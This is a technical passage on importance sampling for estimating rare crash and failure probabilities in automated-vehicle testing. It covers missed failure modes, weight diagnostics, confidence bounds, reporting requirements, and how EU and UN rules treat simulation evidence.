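The mixture centred on both thresholds works best, but the tester has to find both first, for example by repeating the search from several starting points. If half the starts lead to each tail, ten starts will miss a given tail about once in a thousand attempts. In a larger problem, only 1% of starts might lead to a given mode. Ten starts would then miss it 90% of the time, and the tester would need about 300 starts for a 95% chance of finding it.

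Another way is to search more widely at first. With a standard deviation of 3, about 9% of runs land in the right tail and 10% in the left, so a small batch finds both. This proposal is good enough for the final estimate too, because there is only one input. If the tester also widened 19 irrelevant inputs this much, the final estimate would take about 6 billion runs. It is therefore better to widen only the early stages, as Gao and Karniadakis do with their heavy-tailed components. Even that search did not fully capture the third region in their test.

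A defensive mixture protects against modes that the search has missed. It draws a share α of the runs from the input distribution and the rest from the chosen proposal, which caps every weight at 1/α, as in the traffic proposals. If the chosen proposal is good, the mixture needs only slightly more runs. For a system with only the right tail, α = 0.1 raises the number of runs needed for a 10% error from 450 to about 510.

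For the two-tail system, the defensive mixture keeps the variance manageable but rarely finds the left tail. Each run lands there with probability α times 7.23 × 10⁻⁵, or about 7 in a million. In 93% of 10,000-run tests, no run lands there, and the tester again reports 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an error of about 2%. In most of the others, a single run with weight 10 raises the estimate to about 0.001, which is ten times too high. The reported relative standard error is then close to 100%, which warns the tester that something is wrong. The tester needs about 414,000 runs for a 95% chance of such a warning.

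For finding unknown modes, the defensive mixture is equivalent to naive Monte Carlo with αn runs. If a test of 10,000 runs includes 1,000 from the input distribution and none of these fails, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the missed modes have a total probability below 0.003, which is almost a hundred times the estimate.

### Enclosing the failure region

Arief and colleagues deal with missed modes by treating conditions as failures unless there is evidence that they are safe. Their method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), uses a trained network to compute the upper bound described earlier with dominating points. Under the method's monotonicity assumption, each passing run in the first batch shows that all the less extreme conditions in the box between it and the origin are also safe. The network may classify a condition as safe only if it lies inside one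 of these boxes, so the conditions it classifies as failures include the entire true failure region. The dominating points of this set are used to construct the proposal. The network then classifies the final sample without any simulator runs.

In the two-tail example, monotonicity means that moving further from zero on the same side never turns a failure into a pass. Suppose the most extreme passing runs are at 3.7 and −3.5. The tightest enclosure is everything outside that interval, which has probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, about three times P_F. If the first batch's passing runs had reached only −2 on the left, the bound would be 0.023. With no passing runs on the left, it would be about one half. Poor exploration of a region therefore loosens the bound instead of making the estimate too low.

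If the monotonicity assumption is false, the upper bound on P_F can be too low. Suppose the system also fails between −3.0 and −2.9, which raises P_F to 6.2 × 10⁻⁴. After a passing run at −3.5, the tester would wrongly count that interval as safe and report an upper bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Any failure less extreme than a passing run disproves monotonicity, so the tester should look for such pairs, although finding none does not prove that the assumption holds.

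When monotonicity and some technical conditions hold, Arief and colleagues prove that the estimate is very unlikely to fall below P_F by more than a chosen fraction. The number of runs needed grows only like a power of log(1/P_F). A poor classifier loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. The classifier may be poor because the network is too simple to follow the boundary, or so flexible that it fits the noise in the first batch.

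### The car-following experiment

Arief and colleagues applied Deep-PrAE to an automated car following a human driver for 60 seconds. The human driver's throttle changes randomly every four seconds, which gives 15 normally distributed inputs, and a crash occurs when the gap between the cars falls below zero. The automated car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard traffic formula, so it is not a learned system. A parameter limits how hard the car can brake, and weaker braking makes crashes more common.

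Naive Monte Carlo produced no crashes in 10,000 samples. A simpler version of Deep-PrAE uses the certified boxes directly, without a neural network. The boxes' rough edges produced 5,644 dominating points, compared with 42 for the network's smoother boundary. Finding the larger set took four times as long, and the resulting bound was looser, with three times the relative error.

For the weakest brakes, Arief and colleagues calculate that 1,000 simulator runs would give a relative error of about 1% in around 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for naive Monte Carlo. The 1% is the error in computing the method's upper bound on the crash probability, and it excludes the gap between that bound and the true probability, which nobody knew.

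Splitting and the single-normal cross-entropy method both gave stable estimates, but these were lower than the estimates from a 64-component mixture and from a version of Deep-PrAE that counts real crashes in the final sample. Neither of the higher estimates has a guarantee, but missed failure modes usually make an estimate too low, so the gap suggests that the stable methods missed some.

The evidence for monotonicity is limited. Arief and colleagues plotted the crash regions for pairs of inputs drawn from five of the 15, holding the other inputs fixed, and the regions looked monotone. They describe the problem as close to monotone, so the proof does not strictly cover it. For systems that are clearly not monotone, they suggest learning a transformation of the inputs that makes the problem monotone, but leave this to future work.

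### Estimating the rate itself

An upper bound is hard to use for comparing two versions of a car, because the safer version can have the looser bound. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* therefore drops the enclosure. Its method, Deep IS, uses the network's ordinary boundary and runs the real system on the final sample, so the result is an estimate of P_F. The paper also tests a way to tighten the bound by collecting the first batch in several rounds and sampling near the dominating points found so far.

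In the driving test, one car cuts in ahead while another follows close behind. The traffic-sign test adds random noise to a classifier's input images. The run counts are for a relative error of 20% in the driving test and 10% in the traffic-sign test.

| Method | Driving: runs | Driving: result relative to reference | Signs: runs | Signs: result relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 431,000 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
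| Deep IS | 179,000 | 1.01 | 419,000 | 1.02 |
| Deep-PrAE bound | 32,000 | 5.33 | 118,000 | 14.26 |
| Bound refined in rounds | 40,000 | 2.49 | 199,000 | 9.54 |

In the driving test, naive Monte Carlo needed only 2.4 times as many runs as Deep IS, not counting the work of training the network and finding the dominating points. Estimating the bounds took fewer runs because their values are larger, and a fixed relative error is easier to reach for a larger probability.

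The close agreement with the reference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reference values came from a million naive runs. At a crash probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, those runs would include about 20 crashes, giving a relative standard error above 20%. For the sign classifier, they would include only a few errors. An estimate that missed a tenth of P_F could therefore agree with the reference just as well.

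Deep IS also lacks the protection against missed modes, because it assumes that the network has learned the true failure region. In the sign test, the search for dominating points stopped after 72 hours, having found the first 100, although the paper estimates that there are many more. The final runs use the real classifier, so the estimate is still unbiased, as in the two-tail example.

### What a black-box tester can rule out

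If no test run enters a region A, the results are the same whether or not the system fails there. If the proposal gives A probability q(A), all n runs miss it with probability (1 − q(A))ⁿ. The tester can therefore rule out a missed failure region with 95% confidence only if q(A) is above about 3/n.

A proposal's density must integrate to one, so making some conditions more common than in ordinary use makes others less common. An unknown failure mode might occur under the less common conditions. If the mode could be anywhere, the best protection is to sample from the input distribution itself. Ruling out a missed mode that has a one-in-a-million probability then takes 3 million ordinary runs, and importance sampling cannot reduce that number without further knowledge of the system.

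*Achieving Efficiency in Black-Box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-Structuring Importance Samplers* (Deo and Murthy, 2021) uses a form of such knowledge other than monotonicity. As Arief and colleagues explain, the method assumes that the failure score grows at a known rate far from the origin, so severe failures resemble scaled-up mild ones. In the two-tail system, about 5% of ordinary runs land above 2 or below −1.9, and doubling those values gives failures in both tails. The method would not help with a failure mode that has no milder counterpart, such as a software fault triggered by one narrow combination of inputs.

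A black-box tester can show that a system is unsafe much more easily than that it is safe. The weighted terms are never negative and their expected value is at most P_F, so by Markov's inequality the estimate exceeds 20 times P_F in at most 5% of tests, whatever the proposal. An estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that P_F is at least 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the requirement is at most one failure in a million, the tester can reject the two-tail system without finding its left tail. No matching inequality gives an upper bound on P_F.

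## Checking an estimate and stating its uncertainty

Someone who has to accept or reject a reported failure rate needs to see the individual weights, not just the final figure. A sensible order is to start with the checks that take the least work:

1. Confirm that the tester fixed the proposal and the number of runs before drawing the final sample. If not, ask for a new sample.
2. Recompute the estimate from the list of failures and their weights. Compute the effective sample size over the failures and the largest weight's share of the total.
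3. Fit the Pareto shape, described below, to the weights of the failures. If it is above its threshold, disregard the stated interval.
4. Look for missed failure modes, using evidence from outside the sample.
5. Compare the result with the required rate. Accept only if the upper end of the interval is below the requirement and step 4 found nothing. Reject the system if the estimate is more than 20 times the requirement, which Markov's inequality justifies for any proposal. Otherwise, ask for more runs.

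### Effective sample size

Take independent results h₁, …, h_n that all have variance v, and treat their weights as fixed. The weighted average Σwh/Σw then has variance v · Σw²/(Σw)². A plain average of m results has variance v/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σw)²/Σw²,

which is the effective sample size.

Suppose a test of 1,000 runs produces ten failures with the following weights, in thousandths: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 15. The weights add up to 20 and their squares add up to 228.3, so the effective sample size is 20²/228.3, or about 1.8. The table shows what the tester would have seen without the last failure.

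| | All ten failures | Without the largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Largest weight's share | 75% | 20% |
| Effective sample size | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Relative standard error | 75% | 36% |

Without that one run, the estimate is four times lower and every diagnostic looks better. A high effective sample size is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, although a low one reliably indicates a problem.

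When the effective sample size m is computed from only the failures among n runs, the relative standard error estimated from the sample is exactly √(1/m − 1/n). For a given n, the two figures carry the same information, so reporting both provides only one check. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) pairs the effective sample size with the largest weight's share of the total, which at least shows whether a single run accounts for most of the estimate.

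The usual formula for effective sample size in the statistics literature sums over all runs, including those that pass, so its result can be too high or too low. If the proposal is the input distribution itself, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is n, even if no run fails. In the earlier example with failure at Z ≥ 4 and a proposal centred on 4, a test of 450 runs has an effective sample size of about 80 over the failures. Over all runs it is typically about 5, because a few passing runs far below 4 have huge weights, although these don't enter the estimate.

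*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the usual formula for effective sample size to a series of approximations that drop the quantity being estimated. The formula therefore gives the same number for every quantity estimated from a set of weighted runs, even if those runs estimate one quantity well and another very poorly. It also never falls below 1, although the true effective sample size is zero when the estimate has infinite variance.

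### Why the usual interval misses too often

The standard 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the sample size n is large enough for the average to be roughly normally distributed and for the variance to be estimated accurately from the sample. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that approximating the variance is usually harder than estimating the quantity itself.

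For example, suppose a proposal produces two kinds of failure. The first occurs in half of all runs, with weight P_F. The second occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, with weight 500 P_F. Each kind therefore accounts for half of the failure probability. The table shows the possible results of a 1,000-run test, as multiples of P_F.

| Failures of the second kind | Share of tests | Estimate | 95% interval |
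|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.0 | 0.02 to 1.98 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.5 | 0.12 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 6% | 2.0 | 0.31 to 3.69 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 2.5 or more | wider still |

The interval contains the true value in only 63% of tests, and nearly all the misses are underestimates. The lowest estimate also has by far the narrowest interval, because its sample is missing the runs that would have raised both the estimate and the estimated variance. In general, the covariance between the sample mean and the sample variance is the third central moment divided by n, which is positive for any distribution with a long right tail. With 25,000 runs, the second kind of failure occurs about 25 times and the interval's coverage rises to about 95%.

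Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the estimated variance is not a sound test of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a number of runs after which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, whatever the target and proposal. The number of runs needed for an accurate estimate has no such limit, so for some targets and proposals the test will probably pass too early. The proof establishes this problem only in principle, since the number of runs it gives for a tolerance of 0.1 is about 10³⁰³. But the paper also shows the problem in a small example, which uses 100 tosses of a fair coin to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples and was misleading about the actual error.

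### Stopping early and choosing the best-looking result

Many testers keep sampling until the interval is narrow enough, as the lane-change and highway studies did. This makes the problem worse, because a test is most likely to stop while its estimate is too low.

In the example with two kinds of failure, suppose the tester stops when the relative standard error reaches 10%. If the second kind does not appear, this takes about 100 runs. About 90% of tests end this way, and their estimates are half the true failure probability, P_F. The other 10% continue for about 25,000 runs and give roughly the right answer. Under this stopping rule, the interval therefore contains P_F in only about 10% of tests. The rule also biases the estimate, which averages about 0.55 P_F over all tests.

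The remedy is to use a separate pilot sample to choose n before drawing the final sample, and to report the result however wide the interval is. This removes the bias from stopping, but n can still be too small, as it was with 1,000 runs.

The same kind of selection occurs when a tester fits the proposal and computes the estimate from the same runs. The estimate may then be biased, because q depends on the runs being averaged. Suppose a tester tries five proposals that all behave like the one in the example, with 1,000 runs each, and reports the result with the smallest standard error. There is a 90% chance that at least one of the five tests contains no failure of the second kind, in which case the tester will report half of P_F.

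The cross-entropy method and the two-stage method of Arief and colleagues avoid this by drawing a fresh final sample. The state-dependent method described earlier reuses its early runs and is still unbiased, but those runs are not independent draws from one distribution, so the usual standard error does not automatically apply.

### The Pareto shape of the weights

Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest 20% of the n weights, or to the largest 3√n if that is fewer. The distribution's shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is. For k above zero, the weights have finite moments up to order 1/k, so their variance is finite when k is below 0.5 and their mean is infinite when k is above 1.

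The parameter also determines how much extra runs help. When k is below 0.5, halving the error of a plain weighted average takes four times as many runs. Between 0.5 and 1, the error shrinks like n^(k−1), so halving it takes ten times as many runs at k = 0.7 and about a thousand times as many at k = 0.9. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a warning when the fitted value exceeds

min(1 − 1/log₁₀ n, 0.7).

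This threshold is 0.5 for 100 weights, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for more than about 2,000. An estimate can fail the check even when its variance is finite, because a very high limit on the weights has the same practical effect as no limit.

For a failure probability, the tester should fit k to the weights of the failures only and use the number of failures as n in the threshold. In the tail example with a proposal centred on 4, no failure can have a weight above exp(−8), so the tail of these weights is harmless. Fitting k to all the runs would give a value well above 1, and the tester would reject a good proposal.

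The method can also smooth the weights by replacing the largest ones with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted Pareto distribution, capped at the largest original weight. Smoothed estimates vary less and have finite variance for k between 0.5 and 1, but they are biased. An older method, truncation, caps each weight at √n times the average. In the test with ten listed failures, the average contribution is 0.02 thousandths, so the cap is 0.63 thousandths and the estimate falls by three quarters. In a 2017 version of the paper, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry found that smoothing was less biased than truncation, and that raw weights had the least bias but the most variation.

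Limiting large weights tends to bias the estimated failure probability downward, which makes the system look safer. A tester who smooths the weights should therefore also report the raw estimate, and treat a large difference between the two as a reason for more runs.

### How many runs are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis also answer the question that the estimated variance cannot. For a rare event, the target is the zero-variance proposal q₀. Let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q₀ to q, which the cross-entropy method minimises. The number of runs needed is then roughly

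n ≈ exp(D).

For naive Monte Carlo, q₀/p equals 1/P_F at every failure, so D = log(1/P_F) and exp(D) = 1/P_F, as expected. The theorem implies that the estimate will probably be too low if the number of runs n is far below exp(D), and that the average relative error will be small if n is far above it. How far depends on s, the typical fluctuation of log(q₀/q) among failures, so the threshold is precise only to within a factor of about exp(s).

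In the example with two kinds of failure, q₀/q is 1 for the first and 500 for the second. Since each kind has half the probability, D is half of log 500, or 3.1, and exp(D) is only 22. The fluctuation s is also 3.1, so the upper end of the range is exp(6.2), or 500. The true requirement is at that upper end, because the tester cannot get a good estimate without seeing the second kind of failure.

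*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces this range with an exact condition. In a sequence of problems where failures may become rarer or the number of dimensions may grow, the estimate's error relative to P_F tends to zero if and only if q₀(Y)/q(Y) divided by n tends to zero, where Y is a random failure drawn from q₀. So n must be much larger than q₀/q for failures that make up nearly all of the failure probability. In the example, this means far more than 500 runs.

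They also show how far this criterion can differ from variance. If the system fails beyond a plane and the proposal is the normal distribution closest to q₀, D tends to about 0.42 as failures get rarer, so any growing number of runs is enough for convergence, even though the estimate has infinite variance. They conjecture that naive Monte Carlo may converge faster once there are enough runs for it to converge too. So neither exp(D) nor the variance is enough on its own to describe a proposal.

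Computing D requires knowing the failure region, and Chatterjee and Diaconis expect estimates of D from the sample to suffer from the same problem as the estimated variance. They suggest repeating the test several times and averaging the largest weight's share of the total, with 0.01 as a possible threshold. In the example, 37% of 1,000-run tests contain no failures of the second kind, and each of these tests passes with a share of 0.002. The average over many tests is about 0.26, far above the threshold. The check does not detect missing failures that are so rare under q that none of the repetitions includes one.

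### Intervals that hold for any number of runs

Some bounds do not rely on the average being normal. They need independent runs, a fixed n and a known limit W on the weight of any failure. An empirical Bernstein bound then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P_F ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results, counting passes as zero. The last term allows for large weights that the sample may not include. For 95% confidence, it is about 8.6 W/n.

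How tight the bound is therefore depends on W. In the tail example, if the tester knows that every failure lies at or above 4, W is exp(−8). With 10,000 runs, the upper bound is then typically 7% above the estimate. If the tester does not know this and draws 10% of the runs from the input distribution, W is 10 and the last term of the bound alone is 0.0086, about 270 times P_F.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to check starting conditions. A viable initial set is a set of starting conditions from which a controlled system meets its specification. Engineers often compute it from a simplified model, so the system may fail from some of these conditions in a detailed simulation. The method searches the set for failures with a Gaussian process, encloses the predicted failures in a polytope, and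 samples from a mixture of a distribution over that polytope and the original distribution of starting conditions.

In one test, on cruise control, the simplified model assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, while the detailed one allowed only 3, which gave a failure probability of 0.00845. The weighted bound approached this value faster than the standard binomial bound from naive Monte Carlo. In the other test, a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs and a permitted error probability of one in a million, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound 0.0143. The reference value from 100 million naive runs was about 0.0137.

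The learned polytope missed some of the quadrotor's failures, but 85% of the runs came from the original distribution, which kept the bound valid and every weight below 1.18. However, failures were common in both tests, at about 1%. Showing that P_F is below one in a million with this bound takes at least 8.6 million runs, because W is at least 1 for any such mixture. Naive Monte Carlo needs only 3 million if none of them fails. A valid upper bound with far fewer runs requires outside knowledge of a limit on the weights of all failures, including unseen ones.

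### Checks from outside the sample

As the two-tail example showed, no diagnostic that uses only the samples can detect a failure mode that no run reached. This includes the effective sample size, the Pareto shape and the estimated variance. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) warns that many sampled failures with moderate weights can make the sample variance look reliable. Bai and colleagues give a similar case in which practically every 1,000-run test gives an estimate about 46% too low, and leave developing a diagnostic to future work.

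The most useful outside check is to collect failures from other sources, such as falsification, adaptive stress testing, earlier software versions and accident reports, and compute the weight p/q for each. This requires no new simulation if the failure is already confirmed for the current system. The tester then compares each weight with n · P̂, the total weight in the final sample. With 10,000 runs and an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the total is 0.32. A known failure with a weight of 10 would raise the estimate about thirtyfold if it appeared in the sample, so the proposal samples that region too rarely. The tester can add a component to the proposal there, although a single failure does not show how much probability the region holds.

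Another check is to repeat the whole procedure, including the search, for a milder event such as a near miss. If near misses have a probability of 0.001, 100,000 naive runs will contain about 100 of them and give an independent estimate to within about 10%. If importance sampling gives a much lower estimate, its search is missing a mode. Agreement between the two estimates is reassuring only for failures that have milder counterparts.

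Repeating the procedure with new random seeds reveals modes that the search finds only some of the time, though the three-region example showed that repetitions can all give the same wrong answer. Naive runs put an upper bound on the total probability of the failures the search missed, with the usual bound of about 3/n when none of the n runs fails. To catch programming errors, the tester can use the same weights to estimate a probability known exactly from p, such as the chance that the inputs fall in a chosen region near the failures.

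### What a report should contain

A reader can carry out these checks only if the report includes:

- the versions of the system and simulator, the failure score and the threshold γ;
- the input distribution, the data behind it, and the estimates under other plausible fits;
- the final proposal, in a form that lets others compute its density;
- the number of runs used for searching and fitting, and confirmation that none of them entered the estimate;
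- the number of final runs, when the tester fixed it, and any stopping rule;
- the estimate from raw weights and its standard error, with any smoothed estimate shown separately;
- every failure in the final sample, with its conditions and its densities under p and q;
- the effective sample size over the failures, the largest weight's share and the fitted Pareto shape;
- the method used for the interval, including any assumed limit on the weights and the reason for it;
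- the results of every repetition, including those that disagree;
- the number of naive runs and how many of them failed;
- the weights of known failures from other sources, and any failure modes the tester knowingly left out.

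## Using the estimate as safety evidence for automated driving

To decide whether to allow a driverless car on public roads, an authority needs an estimated crash rate, but it also needs to know what rate is acceptable, which roads and weather the estimate covers, and how closely the simulator matches reality. Current rules address these questions but largely let the manufacturer choose the statistical method.

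### What the rules require

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is the binding text for fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, on a set route or in a car park. Under it, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criterion, and a footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure.

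The regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle does not increase risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, so the evidence must address both an overall target and scenario coverage. An importance-sampling estimate could support the overall target, although the regulation does not mention the method.

Some scenarios have fixed limits. If a vehicle cuts in while travelling 60 km/h slower than the automated car, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above 1.64 seconds, provided the other vehicle was visible beforehand and the car's occupants are seated and belted. A crash at a shorter time to collision adds to the crash rate but does not breach this limit.

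*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment, adds scenario tests for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the two versions of these rules. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, can turn into national law.

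The UN Regulation on driverless vehicles is not yet in force in December 2026. The Secretary-General received it on 28 July, and countries have six months to object, according to a depositary notice (United Nations, 2026). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) had reported that the rules were expected to enter into force within about a month.

Both versions require the manufacturer to show, in a safety case, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, and regulators check whether the scenarios in the safety case cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and on-road monitoring than on strict test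 methods and pass/fail criteria.

National rules vary:

- **United States:** No federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the US road-safety regulator invited comments on the draft Global Technical Regulation.
- **China:** The country's representative told the UN working party that its national regulation builds on the same draft, with more detailed provisions.
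- **United Kingdom:** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. It sets no numerical rate.

Liu and colleagues also review the industry standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario tests. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's intended functions are inadequate. UL 4600 covers the whole safety case. Neither their review nor these accounts of the UN rules mentions a requirement to use importance sampling.

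### What makes a simulator credible

The European Commission allows simulation as evidence but not as a replacement for physical tests. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road. To use simulation results as well, the manufacturer has to:

1. compare the simulator with real measurements, such as detection rates, speeds and the moment when braking begins, and meet a stated accuracy threshold;
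2. find the parameters that affect the results most, and show that it has calibrated them well;
3. work out how uncertainty in the data, the parameters and the model's structure affects the results, and add safety margins where necessary;
4. record the software version behind every result, and make random simulations exactly repeatable.

The confidence interval from importance sampling covers only sampling error, not errors in the tyre model or in the assumed behaviour of other drivers.

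Importance sampling also makes validation harder, because it concentrates runs on extreme conditions. A simulator may reproduce ordinary braking accurately but be wrong about a car at the limit of its tyres' grip, where many of the weighted crashes happen. The tester can use the weights to identify the failures that contribute most to the estimate and reproduce those first on a test track, using soft targets in place of other road users.

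The UN approach is similar. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), authorities would judge whether simulation evidence is suitable and could demand audits or further tests. A June 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

### Comparing an estimate with a threshold

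Suppose a manufacturer claims that its shuttle causes fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour on a fixed urban route. Each simulated drive lasts half an hour, so the threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per drive. Each crash counts as the expected number of deaths it would cause, much as the lane-change study counted injuries. The final sample gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 30% of the estimate. The table shows three possible results.

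| Estimated deaths per drive | Estimated deaths per hour | 95% interval per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.49 to 0.91 × 10⁻⁷ | Meets the threshold |
| 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.63 to 1.17 × 10⁻⁷ | Undecided |
| 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.05 to 1.95 × 10⁻⁷ | Misses the threshold |

If the half-width is 30% of the estimate, the system clearly meets the threshold when the estimate is below 77% of it and clearly misses when the estimate is above 143%. Settling the middle case would require a half-width of 11%, which takes about seven times as many runs. The tester should fix the number of runs in advance and draw a fresh sample.

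Even the first result holds only if the search missed no important failure mode and the simulator is accurate. If validation cannot rule out a real death rate 20% higher than the simulated one, the upper end of the interval rises to 1.09 × 10⁻⁷ and the shuttle no longer meets the threshold.

The estimate also applies only to the conditions in the simulation. Suppose it rains for 2% of the operating hours and the simulator covers only dry roads. Dry driving could contribute up to 0.89 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which leaves 0.11 × 10⁻⁷ for rain. The manufacturer therefore needs separate evidence that the rate during rain is below 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, about six times the upper limit for dry roads. Alternatively, it can exclude rain from the declared operating conditions, but the shuttle must then detect rain and bring itself to a safe stop.

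The threshold also depends on which human driver is used for comparison. Accident statistics include drivers who are asleep or distracted, whereas the UN rules refer to a competent and careful driver. Liu and colleagues cite research that attributes about 41% of crashes to errors of recognition, such as failing to notice another vehicle, and 7% to sleep and related factors. If a careful driver avoided all of these crashes, and the same shares applied to deaths, a threshold of 10⁻⁷ based on average drivers would fall to 0.52 × 10⁻⁷, and the first result in the table would no longer meet it.

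Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows several ways to define the careful driver and favours none of them. Two manufacturers could therefore use different thresholds and both claim to match a careful driver.

### The case for accepting these estimates

Liu and colleagues argue that tests on predetermined scenarios alone cannot justify large-scale deployment. Modern driving systems depend on neural networks whose failures are hard to predict, so a car may crash in a situation that nobody thought to test. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test limited to extreme cases would therefore leave out many crashes, although the figure does not show that ordinary situations are especially risky, because most driving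 is ordinary.

Scenario tests also usually start with the hazard already present. A car that stays out of other drivers' blind spots will face fewer dangerous cut-ins, but tests that all begin with a cut-in don't measure this benefit. A crash rate from whole drives reflects both how often the car gets into danger and how well it responds.

Liu and colleagues want an independent body to run the tests and treat each car as a black box. Regulators could then compare systems in the same simulated traffic without access to their software. An overall crash rate would also help determine whether automated cars make roads safer on balance, which a list of passed scenarios cannot do.

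The proposed assessment combines the Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates the crash rate, with a Behavioral Competency Test, which resembles a human driving test. For each skill, such as responding to a cut-in, the tester chooses cases of low, medium and high risk, and the car must pass them all. The tester leaves out trivial cases and those in which no car could avoid a collision.

To extend the result to untested cases, they assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The riskier the case, the smaller the range of similar cases this assumption covers. In their cut-in example, they go further and assume that this range contains no hidden failures. The stated confidence therefore depends on an assumption that a finite set of passed tests cannot prove. Still, the two tests together would provide both the overall comparison and the comparison for each scenario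 that the EU regulation requires.

### The case against

Liu and colleagues define behavioural safety for a system that is already "functionally sufficient and free of errors". Their tests give the software the true positions of other vehicles, so a camera that misses a pedestrian cannot cause a simulated crash. But the EU's definition of operational safety explicitly includes missed detections and disturbances such as fog, rain and shadows, so a crash rate from tests that supply true positions can support only part of the safety case.

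Testing the sensors separately does not fully solve this problem. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera and a human driver at the same time, so detection errors and dangerous manoeuvres can coincide. If the tester measures them separately and treats them as independent, the combined estimate will be too low. The simulator has to reproduce both together, which requires realistic sensor data in the conditions that are hardest to model.

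The simulation may leave out other conditions altogether, such as a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic. Failures under these conditions add nothing to the estimate, so leaving them out makes the system look safer. Calibrating the simulator to records of human drivers' accidents does not remove this problem.

Another objection is that the developer may choose the input distribution. Two reasonable fits to the same German motorway recordings gave collision probabilities that differed by a factor of about 40, so a developer could pick the more favourable fit without falsifying any data. The EU regulation offers some protection because manufacturers must support their assumptions with evidence such as recorded driving and accident data, and the values they test in critical scenarios should not be limited to those already observed.

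An authority could go further and specify the input distribution. If the developer supplies the full list of failures and their densities, the authority could also reweight the results under its own distribution.

Outsiders cannot make these checks from what developers have published. Liu and colleagues describe disclosures by three companies. Waymo explains how it judges whether risk is unreasonable, dividing hazards into those from the system's architecture, its behaviour and its operation in service. Cruise lists the areas of safety it covers, including crashworthiness and passenger safety. Aurora bases its process on methods for dealing with malfunctions and inadequate functions. Liu and colleagues do not report an importance-sampling estimate from any of the three, and they found the details of the companies' test protocols largely inaccessible.

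### Simulated and observed crash rates

The most direct check would compare a car's simulated crash rate with its record on public roads. The lane-change, highway and Mcity studies do not make this comparison. The closest is the 2026 comparison of simulated human traffic with Michigan accident records, but the researchers had calibrated the simulation to recorded crash frequencies.

EU rules could eventually produce such comparisons. Manufacturers must report every year on how their vehicles perform in service and show that this is consistent with the safety performance assessed before approval. Deaths are too rare to be much use for this comparison. The EU's small-series scheme limits most types of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran ten hours a day, they would drive about 5.5 million hours a year. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the expected number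 of deaths would be 0.55. A year without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, more than five times the threshold.

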